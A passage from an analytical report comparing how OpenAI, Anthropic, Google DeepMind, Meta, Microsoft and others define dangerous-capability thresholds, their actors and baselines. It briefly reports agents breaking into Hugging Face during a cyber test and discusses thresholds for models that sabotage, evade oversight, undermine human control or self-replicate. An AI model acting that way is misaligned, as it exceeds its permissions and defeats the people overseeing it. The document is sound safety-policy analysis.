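| Replaces the specialist for a new weapon far more harmful than COVID-19 | Met | Met |

Either version could be stricter. Which one applies sooner depends on whether models first become able to assist with the most destructive weapons or to replace specialists for somewhat less destructive ones.

The May wording also closed a gap between Anthropic's two thresholds. In February, a new agent about as harmful as COVID-19 fit neither threshold, because the lower one's title covered only known weapons and the upper one's definition required greater harm. The upper threshold now covers such an agent if the model can replace the specialist.

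The revision also brought Anthropic closer to OpenAI. OpenAI associates its Critical threshold with a threat that "could cause millions of deaths", and COVID-19 killed millions of people. Anthropic's earlier phrase "far beyond" suggested tens or hundreds of millions of deaths, though Anthropic gave no figure.

"Comparable" is still inexact. Estimates of COVID-19's death toll differ severalfold depending on whether they count only confirmed deaths or all excess deaths, and "consequences" could include economic damage. Both versions also refer to a weapon's potential, so an agent that would probably cause a small outbreak could qualify if it might cause a pandemic.

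Few chemical weapons, if any, could meet this standard, because chemicals do not spread from person to person as infections do. Anthropic names chemical weapons in the upper threshold, but the footnote makes that threshold largely biological. For a similar reason, OpenAI gives priority to biological evaluations, citing the "higher potential severity" of biological threats, and uses the results to judge the whole biological and chemical category.

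For known weapons, OpenAI sets a much lower standard of harm. Its framework covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's lower threshold requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages" but gives no number. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk. Requiring harm on that scale would exclude nearly every chemical weapon from the lower threshold, so Anthropic presumably means something less extreme by "catastrophic damages".

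### From four kinds of weapon to two

Both companies once set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category, where they have no High or Critical level. It reasoned that making a working nuclear weapon takes considerable expertise, classified information, fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI also sets thresholds only for risks that it can measure, and it argued that nobody can fully study this subject "outside a classified context".

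These reasons apply less clearly to radiological weapons. OpenAI calls their risks "related but distinct" and doesn't separately explain why it moved them. In its research, OpenAI prioritizes nuclear risks over radiological ones because it thinks nuclear risks are likely to be "of substantially greater severity". Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still covers all four kinds of weapons.

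Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons in February 2026. Its changelog describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and gives no reason for removing them.

Nuclear weapons fit poorly into a scheme that pairs novices with known weapons and more capable actors with novel ones. Most novices could not get the materials, and a more capable actor has little need to invent a new kind of nuclear weapon because existing designs are destructive enough to cause a catastrophe. The main concern is a well-resourced team making a known weapon, and neither company now has a threshold for that combination.

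## The tools the actor is assumed to have already

Two chemistry graduates with the same degree differ in capability if one has a library card and the other has a current chatbot. A threshold's definition of a novice is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the tools and information the novice already has.

The baseline also determines whether the actor's capabilities stay the same over time. If it includes whatever is on the market, a novice in 2026 has that year's chatbots and may be able to do what only a trained researcher could do five years earlier, even though the framework still uses the word "novice".

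A developer can set the baseline as the tools available at a past date or as whatever the public can use on the day of the test. It can also leave out AI and keep every other tool up to date. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly used past dates, and Google DeepMind leaves out generative AI.

### What the companies write

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical threats measures the help a novice gets "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI doesn't explain the year, but presumably chose it because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The date alone doesn't exclude AI, since language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 already existed in 2021. OpenAI's test for which risks to track also gives 2021 as an example, but explicitly refers to existing tools "without access to frontier AI".

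"Unlimited access" makes this novice better equipped than most real ones, who don't have access to every scientific journal. That lowers the measured uplift, because information the novice could already look up doesn't count. OpenAI doesn't say whether "tools" includes laboratory equipment. If it does, testers should also assume the novice has a laboratory, which the framework otherwise leaves open.

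The 2021 baseline applies only to that threshold. For models that speed up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers with their own "2024 baseline". The Critical clause about experts and novel threats has no stated baseline. Its word "enable" implies that the expert could not have done the work without the model, but testers have to decide whether to assume the expert already has other companies' current models.

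Anthropic's 2024 policy compared people who had the model with people who had the online resources of 2023. GPT-4 was online from March 2023, so a tester could have included it in the baseline or left it out. Since May 2026, a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons has been clearer, giving "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of a baseline.

This footnote affects which models meet the threshold. A model meets it if it lets a well-resourced team do what would "otherwise" require recruiting a world-leading specialist. Suppose one company releases such a model to the public. Teams then no longer need the specialist, so without the footnote a second, equally capable model would not meet the threshold. With the baseline set in 2023, both models meet it. Anthropic is less careful in its main text, which describes the specialist's expertise as "currently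 the primary barrier". If public models removed that barrier, the description would no longer apply, although the footnote suggests that Anthropic did not intend this.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the appendix that stated the baseline for its lower threshold, so testers now have to decide what to measure "significantly help" against.

Google DeepMind's weapons threshold requires uplift that leads to additional expected harm in the company's reference scenarios, and a footnote explains that "additional" means "relative to a baseline without generative AI". The same baseline applies to its other misuse thresholds, including the new tracked level. Google DeepMind gives no date for the baseline, so the actor presumably has today's journals, equipment and search engines, but no chatbot. Testers would have to create that situation artificially, because search engines now often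 show AI-written answers above their results. Some protein-design programs are also generative models, so on a literal reading the actor would not have them either.

| Threshold | Stated baseline | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Fixed |
| OpenAI, Critical (expert clause), April 2025 | None | Open |
| Anthropic, lower weapons threshold, October 2024 | Online resources of 2023 | Fixed |
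| Anthropic, lower weapons threshold, since February 2026 | None | Open |
| Anthropic, upper weapons threshold, since May 2026 | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Fixed |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No generative AI | No AI |

### One model, three answers

Suppose a novice attempting a dangerous task succeeds 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 8% with the best models of 2023, 20% with today's public models and 22% with a new model that a company is about to release. These numbers are invented.

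| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift in percentage points | Success with the new model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 17 | 4.4 |
| Best models of 2023 | 8% | 14 | 2.75 |
| Today's public models | 20% | 2 | 1.1 |

If the company counts ten points as meaningful help, the model reaches the threshold on either fixed baseline but not on the moving one. A baseline without generative AI would probably give a result close to the first row. For example, if better equipment and newer publications have raised the novice's chance without AI from 5% to 6% since 2021, the uplift is 16 points.

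These figures are all correct. If novices make ten attempts a year, as in the calculation at the start of this report, they would expect 0.5 successes a year with the tools of 2021, 2.0 with today's public models and 2.2 with the new one. That is an increase of 1.7 since 2021, nearly all of it due to AI, and the new release accounts for 0.2 of it. A figure close to 1.7 therefore measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world, and 0.2 measures what this release will change.

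The 20% figure also assumes that today's public models answer the novice's questions. If those models' safeguards work well, novices using them might succeed only 9% of the time, and the new model, released without safeguards, would add 13 percentage points instead of 2. A company that uses a moving baseline therefore has to know both what its competitors' models can do and how well their safeguards work.

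### The case for a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline keeps risk from building up unnoticed over many releases. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of success with the tools of 2021 and a 20% chance with the best model now public. Two companies then take turns releasing models, and each new model raises the novice's chance by two points over the best one already public. After ten releases, the chance is 40%. If uplift is measured against the best public model at the time of each release, no model adds more than two points, so none reaches a ten-point threshold. But every model in the series exceeds that threshold when compared with the tools of 2021, and the tenth provides 35 points of uplift.

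A company could avoid part of this problem by excluding its own earlier models from the baseline. But in the example, each company compares its model with the other's, so the risk builds up anyway.

One objection to a fixed threshold is that once one model has crossed it, nearly every later model will too, so the result no longer distinguishes between them. For example, Infobae reports that OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind-6 at High in October 2026, after the model passed the company's preset marks on three of four biology evaluations. On one, it scored 85.0% against a mark of 80%, with each refusal counted as correct to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. These marks don't rise as other companies' models improve, so they work much like a fixed baseline, although the tests don't require anyone to work with the tools of 2021.

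But a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards, and it isn't a flaw if it also keeps them in place. A company can use a higher threshold to find out whether a later model is much more dangerous, if that threshold covers the same kind of actor. OpenAI has no higher threshold for help to novices, so a model that gave them 60 points of uplift would be at the same level as one that gave them 17.

A more serious difficulty is that the fixed baseline gets harder to measure every year, so testers increasingly have to estimate it. Testers can stop a control group from using chatbots, but its members will still know what they have already learned from them. Companies also withdraw old models, so the best models of 2023 may not be available for comparison.

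A baseline fixed at a particular date also counts progress unrelated to AI as part of the model's effect. In the example, one of the 17 points comes from better equipment and newer publications. This error hardly matters in 2026, but it might by 2035. Google DeepMind's baseline avoids it by excluding only generative AI, though its testers still have to imagine a world without generative AI.

### The case for a moving baseline

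The moving baseline helps a company judge whether to release a model and how strictly to safeguard it. If the company in the example withholds its model, novices will use the public ones and succeed 20% of the time instead of 22%. Strict safeguards would also lower novices' success rate by at most those two percentage points, while legitimate biologists would face all the refusals.

This argument is most convincing when the public model has open weights, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. It is less convincing when the public model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer could later add a classifier, which would leave the new model as the most helpful one available.

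The main weakness of a moving baseline appears when several companies use one. Suppose three companies each offer a model that gives novices a 20% chance of success, and every other public model is no better than those of 2023. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, since novices could switch to one of the other two. But if all three withdrew their models, the novices' chance would fall to 8%. The three models together therefore provide 12 points of uplift, even though each is measured as providing none.

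A moving baseline also lets the least careful developer affect everyone else's results. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, every other company's next model looks safer by comparison, even though the model itself is no different.

It therefore seems sensible to use a fixed baseline, or one without AI, to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and to consider other public models only when choosing safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind roughly do this, as does Anthropic for novel weapons. But if a company's model reaches a threshold and the company then relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has none, it is in effect using a moving baseline again, so the conditions for relaxing safeguards matter a great deal.

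### Marginal risk and absolute risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other models already make possible, which corresponds to the two points in the example. Its absolute risk is the risk it poses regardless of what competitors have released. This corresponds more closely to the 17 points, minus whatever the company's own safeguards prevent.

In its framework, OpenAI considers the possibility that another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if

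- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause changes only the safeguards, so the model in the example would still be at High. OpenAI would have to decide whether two more points counted as a meaningful increase, and it gives no figure for that. The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's, but they could be only slightly stronger. If every company adopted the clause, the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

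In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This covers other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI does not say whether the three conditions apply to these reviews. If they don't, the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without publicly acknowledging it.

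Google DeepMind's conditions are looser than OpenAI's. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends if that security at least matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI would have to be stricter than its competitor. The passages that allow these comparisons don't require Google DeepMind to announce that it has relied on one.

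Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

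Under the current policy, Anthropic must still report absolute risk. The Risk Report it publishes every three to six months must cover each way its models might cause a catastrophe and analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. In the example, Anthropic could not report only the two points.

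If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

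These rules cover disclosure and approval but don't limit how much marginal risk is acceptable. Anthropic does plan to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 measures for both weapons thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. A competitor's carelessness therefore could not justify removing the classifiers, though it might under Google DeepMind's wording. It could still help justify releasing a model whose remaining risk was high.

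Critics object to that last possibility. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains in a list reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's 2026 policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when it can't give enough assurance about risk. This is largely accurate. Anthropic still promises to delay models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, but only if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It has also made commitments meant to keep it in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

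Whether the change was a mistake depends partly on what a pause by one company would achieve. If competitors carried on as before, the pause would prevent two points of added risk in the example, and Anthropic's argument would have some force. If the pause led even one competitor to hold back too, or gave governments a reason to act, it could achieve much more, and a comparison with today's public models would not show that benefit.

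## Thresholds that name no actor

A baseline assumes an actor, but many thresholds don't name one, especially outside chemical and biological weapons. Some describe a task the model can complete, some describe the model acting on its own, and others describe the pace of AI research. The table sorts the main current examples by type, and two of them combine two types.

| Threshold | What it describes |
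|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High and Critical | A task |
| Google DeepMind, AI research automation | A task |
| OpenAI, biology, second clause of Critical | The model as the agent |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI systems | The model as the agent |
| Google DeepMind, stealth and situational awareness | The model as the agent |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | The model as the agent, or a rate of progress |
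| Anthropic, automated research | A task, or a rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, AI research acceleration | A rate of progress |

### Cyber attacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model with tools reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

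These sentences describe the target instead of the attacker. The target's defences determine how capable the model has to be, much as the actor's training does in the weapons thresholds. OpenAI doesn't define "hardened" any more exactly than "expert". It also doesn't specify whose "bottlenecks" the model has to remove. A criminal gang may lack skilled staff, while a government may lack time.

Google DeepMind (2024) began with two cyber levels and named an actor in only one of them. Its "cyber enablement" level covered models that could enable "an amateur" to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. Its "cyber autonomy" level covered models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The company explained that people with limited expertise could already carry out these opportunistic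 attacks, so automation would mainly make them cheaper and more numerous. Severe attacks on important targets still took expertise, so Google DeepMind named an actor only where skill was the barrier.

By April 2026, Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds no longer mentioned amateurs. Version 3.1 of its framework has one cyber level, for a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The company doesn't describe who would receive the uplift. Unlike the weapons level, the cyber level sets no limit on the actor's resources, so a model that helped only a government's best hackers could reach it.

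Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was similarly general. It defined the third safety level partly by an increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, without specifying the misuser's training or resources. The definition still concerned people using a model to do harm, so automation can't explain why it left the actor unspecified. Such a definition can cover help to anyone, but testers have to decide which kinds of misuser to assess. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no entry for cyber attacks.

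### The model as the agent

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology has a second clause besides the one about experts. A model meets this clause if somebody can connect the model to tools and equipment and it then completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention". The clause doesn't require anyone to know biology, although someone has to own the equipment.

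Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers models that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a model must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this currently applies mostly to models used inside AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained and tested.

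This is close to a description of a threshold actor, with the model as the actor. It covers the model's skill, its access and its position in an organisation, so a company could move a model across the threshold by giving it more access, without changing the model itself. Anthropic also allows for human involvement in the sabotage, since someone might direct the model towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently".

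Google DeepMind's equivalent is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities to get around basic oversight and to find and use details of the setting in which the model runs. A model reaches this level when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because the definition includes the company's uncertainty, better evidence about a model could move it back below the level.

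OpenAI lists two related abilities in its research categories, which have no High or Critical level. One is carrying out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyber attack. The other is a model's ability to survive, replicate and acquire resources while committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm. This second definition applies "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative", so it does not require a human actor.

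### AI research

The only people mentioned in the thresholds for AI research are the developer's own staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Models reach Anthropic's threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those staff cost. A model reaches Google DeepMind's automation level if it can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

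The researchers serve as a measure of the model's ability and are not the people the company fears. Google DeepMind says that outsiders might work much harder than its testers to get dangerous help out of a model, but that it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It therefore treats its own rate of progress as good evidence of what the model can do for others.

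The three companies also have thresholds based on speed, and they set them differently:

- OpenAI's Critical level requires an improvement the size of a model generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up for several months.
- Anthropic requires twice the rate of progress, compared both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase.
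- Google DeepMind requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In 2024 it gave the example of algorithms improving three times as fast.

Anthropic illustrates its figure with a baseline of ninefold growth a year in effective scale, which combines computing power and efficiency. Doubling the rate fits two years' progress into one, which means 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Five times the rate would mean about 59,000-fold growth (9⁵). OpenAI measures progress differently and requires only several months of it, but its speed criterion is clearly much harder to meet.

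A threshold based on the observed speed of research can take effect too late for a developer to prepare. OpenAI calls its speed criterion a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Anthropic counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up research, though its automation level could apply earlier.

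In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released at that level. Zvi quotes descriptions of five tests, including finding the cause of failed experiments and training a small model faster. The threshold compares the model to an assistant for researchers, but all five tests measure what the model produces by itself rather than what researchers achieve with it.

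### The case for omitting the actor

Thresholds name an actor mainly because the same advice helps some people more than others. If a model does the whole task, the user doesn't have to understand or carry out any advice. Anyone who gives the model the same instruction gets the same result, so the threshold doesn't need to specify a novice or an expert.

Suppose ten people a year attempt a certain attack. One has the skills to succeed 20% of the time and the other nine have no chance, so the expected number of successes is 0.2 a year. A model that doubles the skilled person's chance but doesn't help the rest raises the number to 0.4. A model that carries out the whole attack itself, and succeeds 40% of the time for anyone, raises it to 4, however many of the ten are skilled.

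A second argument for thresholds about autonomous models is that if a model causes harm nobody asked for, there is no human beneficiary to name. This happened at OpenAI when agents broke into Hugging Face while running a cybersecurity test.

The first argument holds only if the model carries out the whole attack. A model that completes 95% of an attack may still leave the hardest step to the user, and then the user's skill matters as much as before. A test of whether the model can do the whole attack must therefore prevent the testers' own expertise from affecting the result.

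### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company judged Astra against the two alternatives in its framework. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. When it confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September, it wrote that "with the right tools and access" the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This summary resembles the first alternative, although its wording leaves more room for occasional human intervention than that alternative's "without human intervention".

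OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most relevant test. The company's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and a widely used operating system, and standard research tools. Astra also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the job. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

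Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours.

The tests are good evidence that Astra didn't need an expert's ideas, but slightly weaker evidence that it needed no expert at all. A novice might not have noticed that the first browser version was missing protections, and the resulting attack might then not have worked on the public release.

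Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets", and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Whether this conflicts with OpenAI's finding depends on how well protected a "hardened" system must be and how many systems count as "many".

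### What still differs between users

Users differ in their access to the target. OpenAI supplied the source code, which anyone can download for some critical systems but only the owner has for others. Having the source code may matter less than it used to. OpenAI reports that Astra fully solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts on a benchmark where models must work out how programs function without their source code. However, the problems came from 19 purpose-built programs, not from critical systems.

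Access to the model also differs, mostly by design. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, and the model refuses more kinds of requests from accounts the company considers risky. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, only to vetted customers. These safeguards distinguish between actors, although the threshold names none. That is sensible, since a threshold is meant to measure what the model could do before anyone restricts it.

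An attacker's budget is harder to leave to the safeguards. At a hypothetical price of $5 an hour each, running 64 subagents for the 41 hours of the browser test would cost $13,120. Many criminals could pay that, but few could pay a thousand times as much. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold has no cost limit, so a model that needed $13 million of computing for each attack could meet it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include costs in their thresholds for automated research, and OpenAI could do the same for cyber attacks without naming an actor.

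If only half of the ten attackers in the example can pay for the model, and safeguards stop 90% of those, expected successes with the model fall from 4 to 0.2, even though it works equally well for everyone who can use it.

For the biological clause, equipment may matter more than skill or a computing budget. Most people have a computer, but hardly anyone has a laboratory that a model could run without human help. The claim that any user is the actor is therefore much weaker for biology than for cyber attacks.

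Whether a capability causes harm also depends on the user's intent. NDTV reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to release fixes. A criminal would have used the same list differently. A description of skill or resources would not distinguish these two users, so an actor clause would not help much here unless it specified a malicious actor.

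The second alternative in OpenAI's Critical threshold still requires someone to supply the goal. A gang may choose a company that will pay a ransom, while a government at war may choose a power grid. A model could identify vulnerable targets for either, but the user would still choose between money and destruction, and that choice affects the harm far more than the user's technical skill does.

### What an actor clause would have changed

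Suppose OpenAI's Critical threshold had required Astra to enable a novice to find and exploit the flaws. OpenAI would have had to decide how much the novice could spend and whether they had the source code, then show that such a person could set up the work and recognise a usable result. Astra might well have met this threshold, since the experts contributed so little, but the published tests don't include any novices. Recruiting them could have delayed the finding and the safeguards that came with it.

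OpenAI plans for Astra causing severe harm either through malicious users or through its own unauthorised actions. A clause limiting the threshold to help for novices would also have excluded a model that could attack systems by itself but that novices couldn't direct.

By contrast, a clause about experts could have applied sooner, perhaps to GPT-5.6 Sol. Security researchers who use models normally choose the direction, add their own knowledge and stop the model from pursuing dead ends. With that guidance, a model weaker than Astra might enable an expert to attack hardened systems. Testing this would require a trial that compared experts working with and without the model.

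OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology already covers both cases, because it applies if a model enables an expert or if it can do the work without people. A cyber threshold with the same structure would not have changed Astra's designation, and it would also have covered models that are dangerous only when skilled people use them.

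## Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Nine of the frameworks had capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the Emirati company G42 and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models. The frameworks from NVIDIA, Cohere and South Korea's Naver had none. NVIDIA bases its risk categories on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and Naver gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse.

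METR (2025) had already listed the same twelve developers in March, although sixteen companies had promised frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more had joined since. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists signatories that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Some may have published one since.

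In the table, "METR, December 2025" is the date of METR's quotation. The frameworks themselves first appeared by March 2025.

| Developer and version | Actor, chemical and biological | Weapon | Baseline | Actor, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups of high skill | Known, equivalent to known, or novel | No general-purpose AI | None |
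| Microsoft (METR, December 2025) | Expert, medium-skilled or low-skilled | Known or novel | Public information, at the lowest tier only | Low- or medium-skilled; well-resourced expert |
| Amazon (METR, December 2025) | "Non-subject matter expert" | Any CBRN weapon | Public research and tools | Moderately skilled |
| G42 (METR, December 2025) | Person with "only introductory biology experience"; none for novel weapons | Biological, including novel | None quoted | None |
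| Magic (METR, December 2025) | Non-expert; expert | Pandemic agent; novel biological threat | None quoted | Expert; talented computer science undergraduate |
| xAI, 30 December 2025 | None; a limit on questions answered | Biological and chemical | None | None |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | None; no published limit | CBRN | None | None |

### Amazon, G42 and Magic

A model reaches the weapons threshold in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* if its instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The word "reliably" makes this a demanding test. A model that raised a non-expert's chance of success from 1% to 20% would probably not meet it, because hardly anyone would call a 20% chance reliable. Yet with ten attempts a year, that increase would lead to 1.9 more successes on average.

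Amazon's baseline is "other publicly available research or tools", with internet search as an example. A competitor's free chatbot is also a publicly available tool, so read literally, the baseline rises as such chatbots improve. The non-expert in Amazon's weapons threshold may have no relevant training, but for cyber attacks Amazon describes a more skilled actor, such as someone with an "undergraduate level understanding" of offensive cyber operations.

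The individual with introductory biology experience in G42's framework resembles the student in OpenAI's 2023 example. G42 names no actor for the design of novel weapons or for cyber attacks. Its cyber threshold refers to "unsecured or secured targets", which covers every target.

Magic describes one actor more exactly than any other developer in METR's comparison does. One of its conditions for cyber attacks describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. A model meets the condition if this person has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic does not quantify this chance. A model meets another condition if it cuts an expert's costs of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten.

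Magic calls these levels illustrative, and its biological threshold contains nothing as exact, only a "non-expert malicious actor" and "an expert".

### Microsoft's middle tier

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which shares its name with OpenAI's document of May 2026, ranks models as low, medium, high or critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tier depends on both the actor's skill and the threat:

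| Actor | Known threat | Novel threat | Highly dangerous novel threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium-skilled actor | High | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Low-skilled actor | Critical | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

This is close to OpenAI's 2023 beta, which also paired experts with known threats, though OpenAI later dropped that pairing. Microsoft defines its expert more clearly than OpenAI did, as someone with "PhD level education in related fields". Google DeepMind's 2024 definition also required a doctorate, but not in a related field. Microsoft's medium-skilled actor has, for example, a "STEM education", which could mean a doctorate in engineering or a two-year technical diploma. METR quotes no definition of the low-skilled actor, who presumably has less training.

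The extra tier lets Microsoft distinguish between models that would otherwise fall in the same tier. Suppose ten percentage points count as meaningful uplift, and two models help people with a known biological threat. The first adds 12 points for biology graduates and 1 point for people without scientific training, while the second adds 40 and 15 points respectively. Both models are High under OpenAI's current framework. Under Microsoft's, the first is High and the second is Critical, assuming the second model's help also "significantly lowers the barriers" for people without training.

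Besides the actor, the tiers differ in how much the model helps and with which steps. At Medium, the model provides "some assistance" with developing a weapon. At High, it must provide meaningful uplift with both developing and delivering one. Anthropic's main table also requires help with both steps. Testers could find it hard to tell whether a model moved up a tier because it helped less skilled people or because it helped the same people more.

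Microsoft's cyber tiers are less clearly separated. High covers meaningful uplift for a "low-to-medium skilled actor" who carries out highly disruptive attacks, for instance by discovering new chains of software flaws. Critical covers uplift for a low-skilled actor who finds and exploits major vulnerabilities. A low-skilled person who uses a model to find such flaws seems to fit both tiers. Critical also applies if a model enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold has no clause of this kind.

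### Meta's outcomes

Meta replaced its 2025 Frontier AI Framework with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it calls version 2. The text is undated, but the website CalcSnippets dates Meta's post about it to 8 April 2026. Both versions start from catastrophic outcomes, and in version 2 each of the three chemical and biological outcomes has its own actors:

- Known, medium-impact weapons spread to "low and moderate skill actors", who work in small cells.
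- High-impact weapons equivalent to known agents spread to well-resourced groups of "high-skilled actors".
- High-skilled actors with extensive resources develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities.

The second outcome pairs a capable team with a known weapon, a combination that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now uses. Meta also says it considered state actors, though none of its chemical and biological scenarios mentions a state.

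Meta doesn't define low, moderate or high skill. It uses academic levels only to describe the model. A model that could contribute to the first outcome might have "PhD level proficiency" in the relevant specialty and be able to summarise technical information for non-experts. Testers can check for both abilities without recruiting participants, but to find out what a low-skilled cell could do with such a model, they would still have to decide who counts as low-skilled.

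Meta barely changed the actors in its scenarios in 2026, but it did change the help they receive. In one 2025 scenario, small cells could "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols, and in another they acquired both "scientific and operational capabilities". Meta replaced the first with a scenario about making low-impact attacks more harmful, and the second now mentions only scientific capabilities. A model that supplies knowledge but no practical skill therefore fits the new wording more easily.

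Meta's 2025 framework defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. On a strict reading, two equally capable models could both fail to meet that test, because neither would uniquely enable the scenario. A model now reaches High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, which removes most of the problem.

#### Why the actor does not set the level

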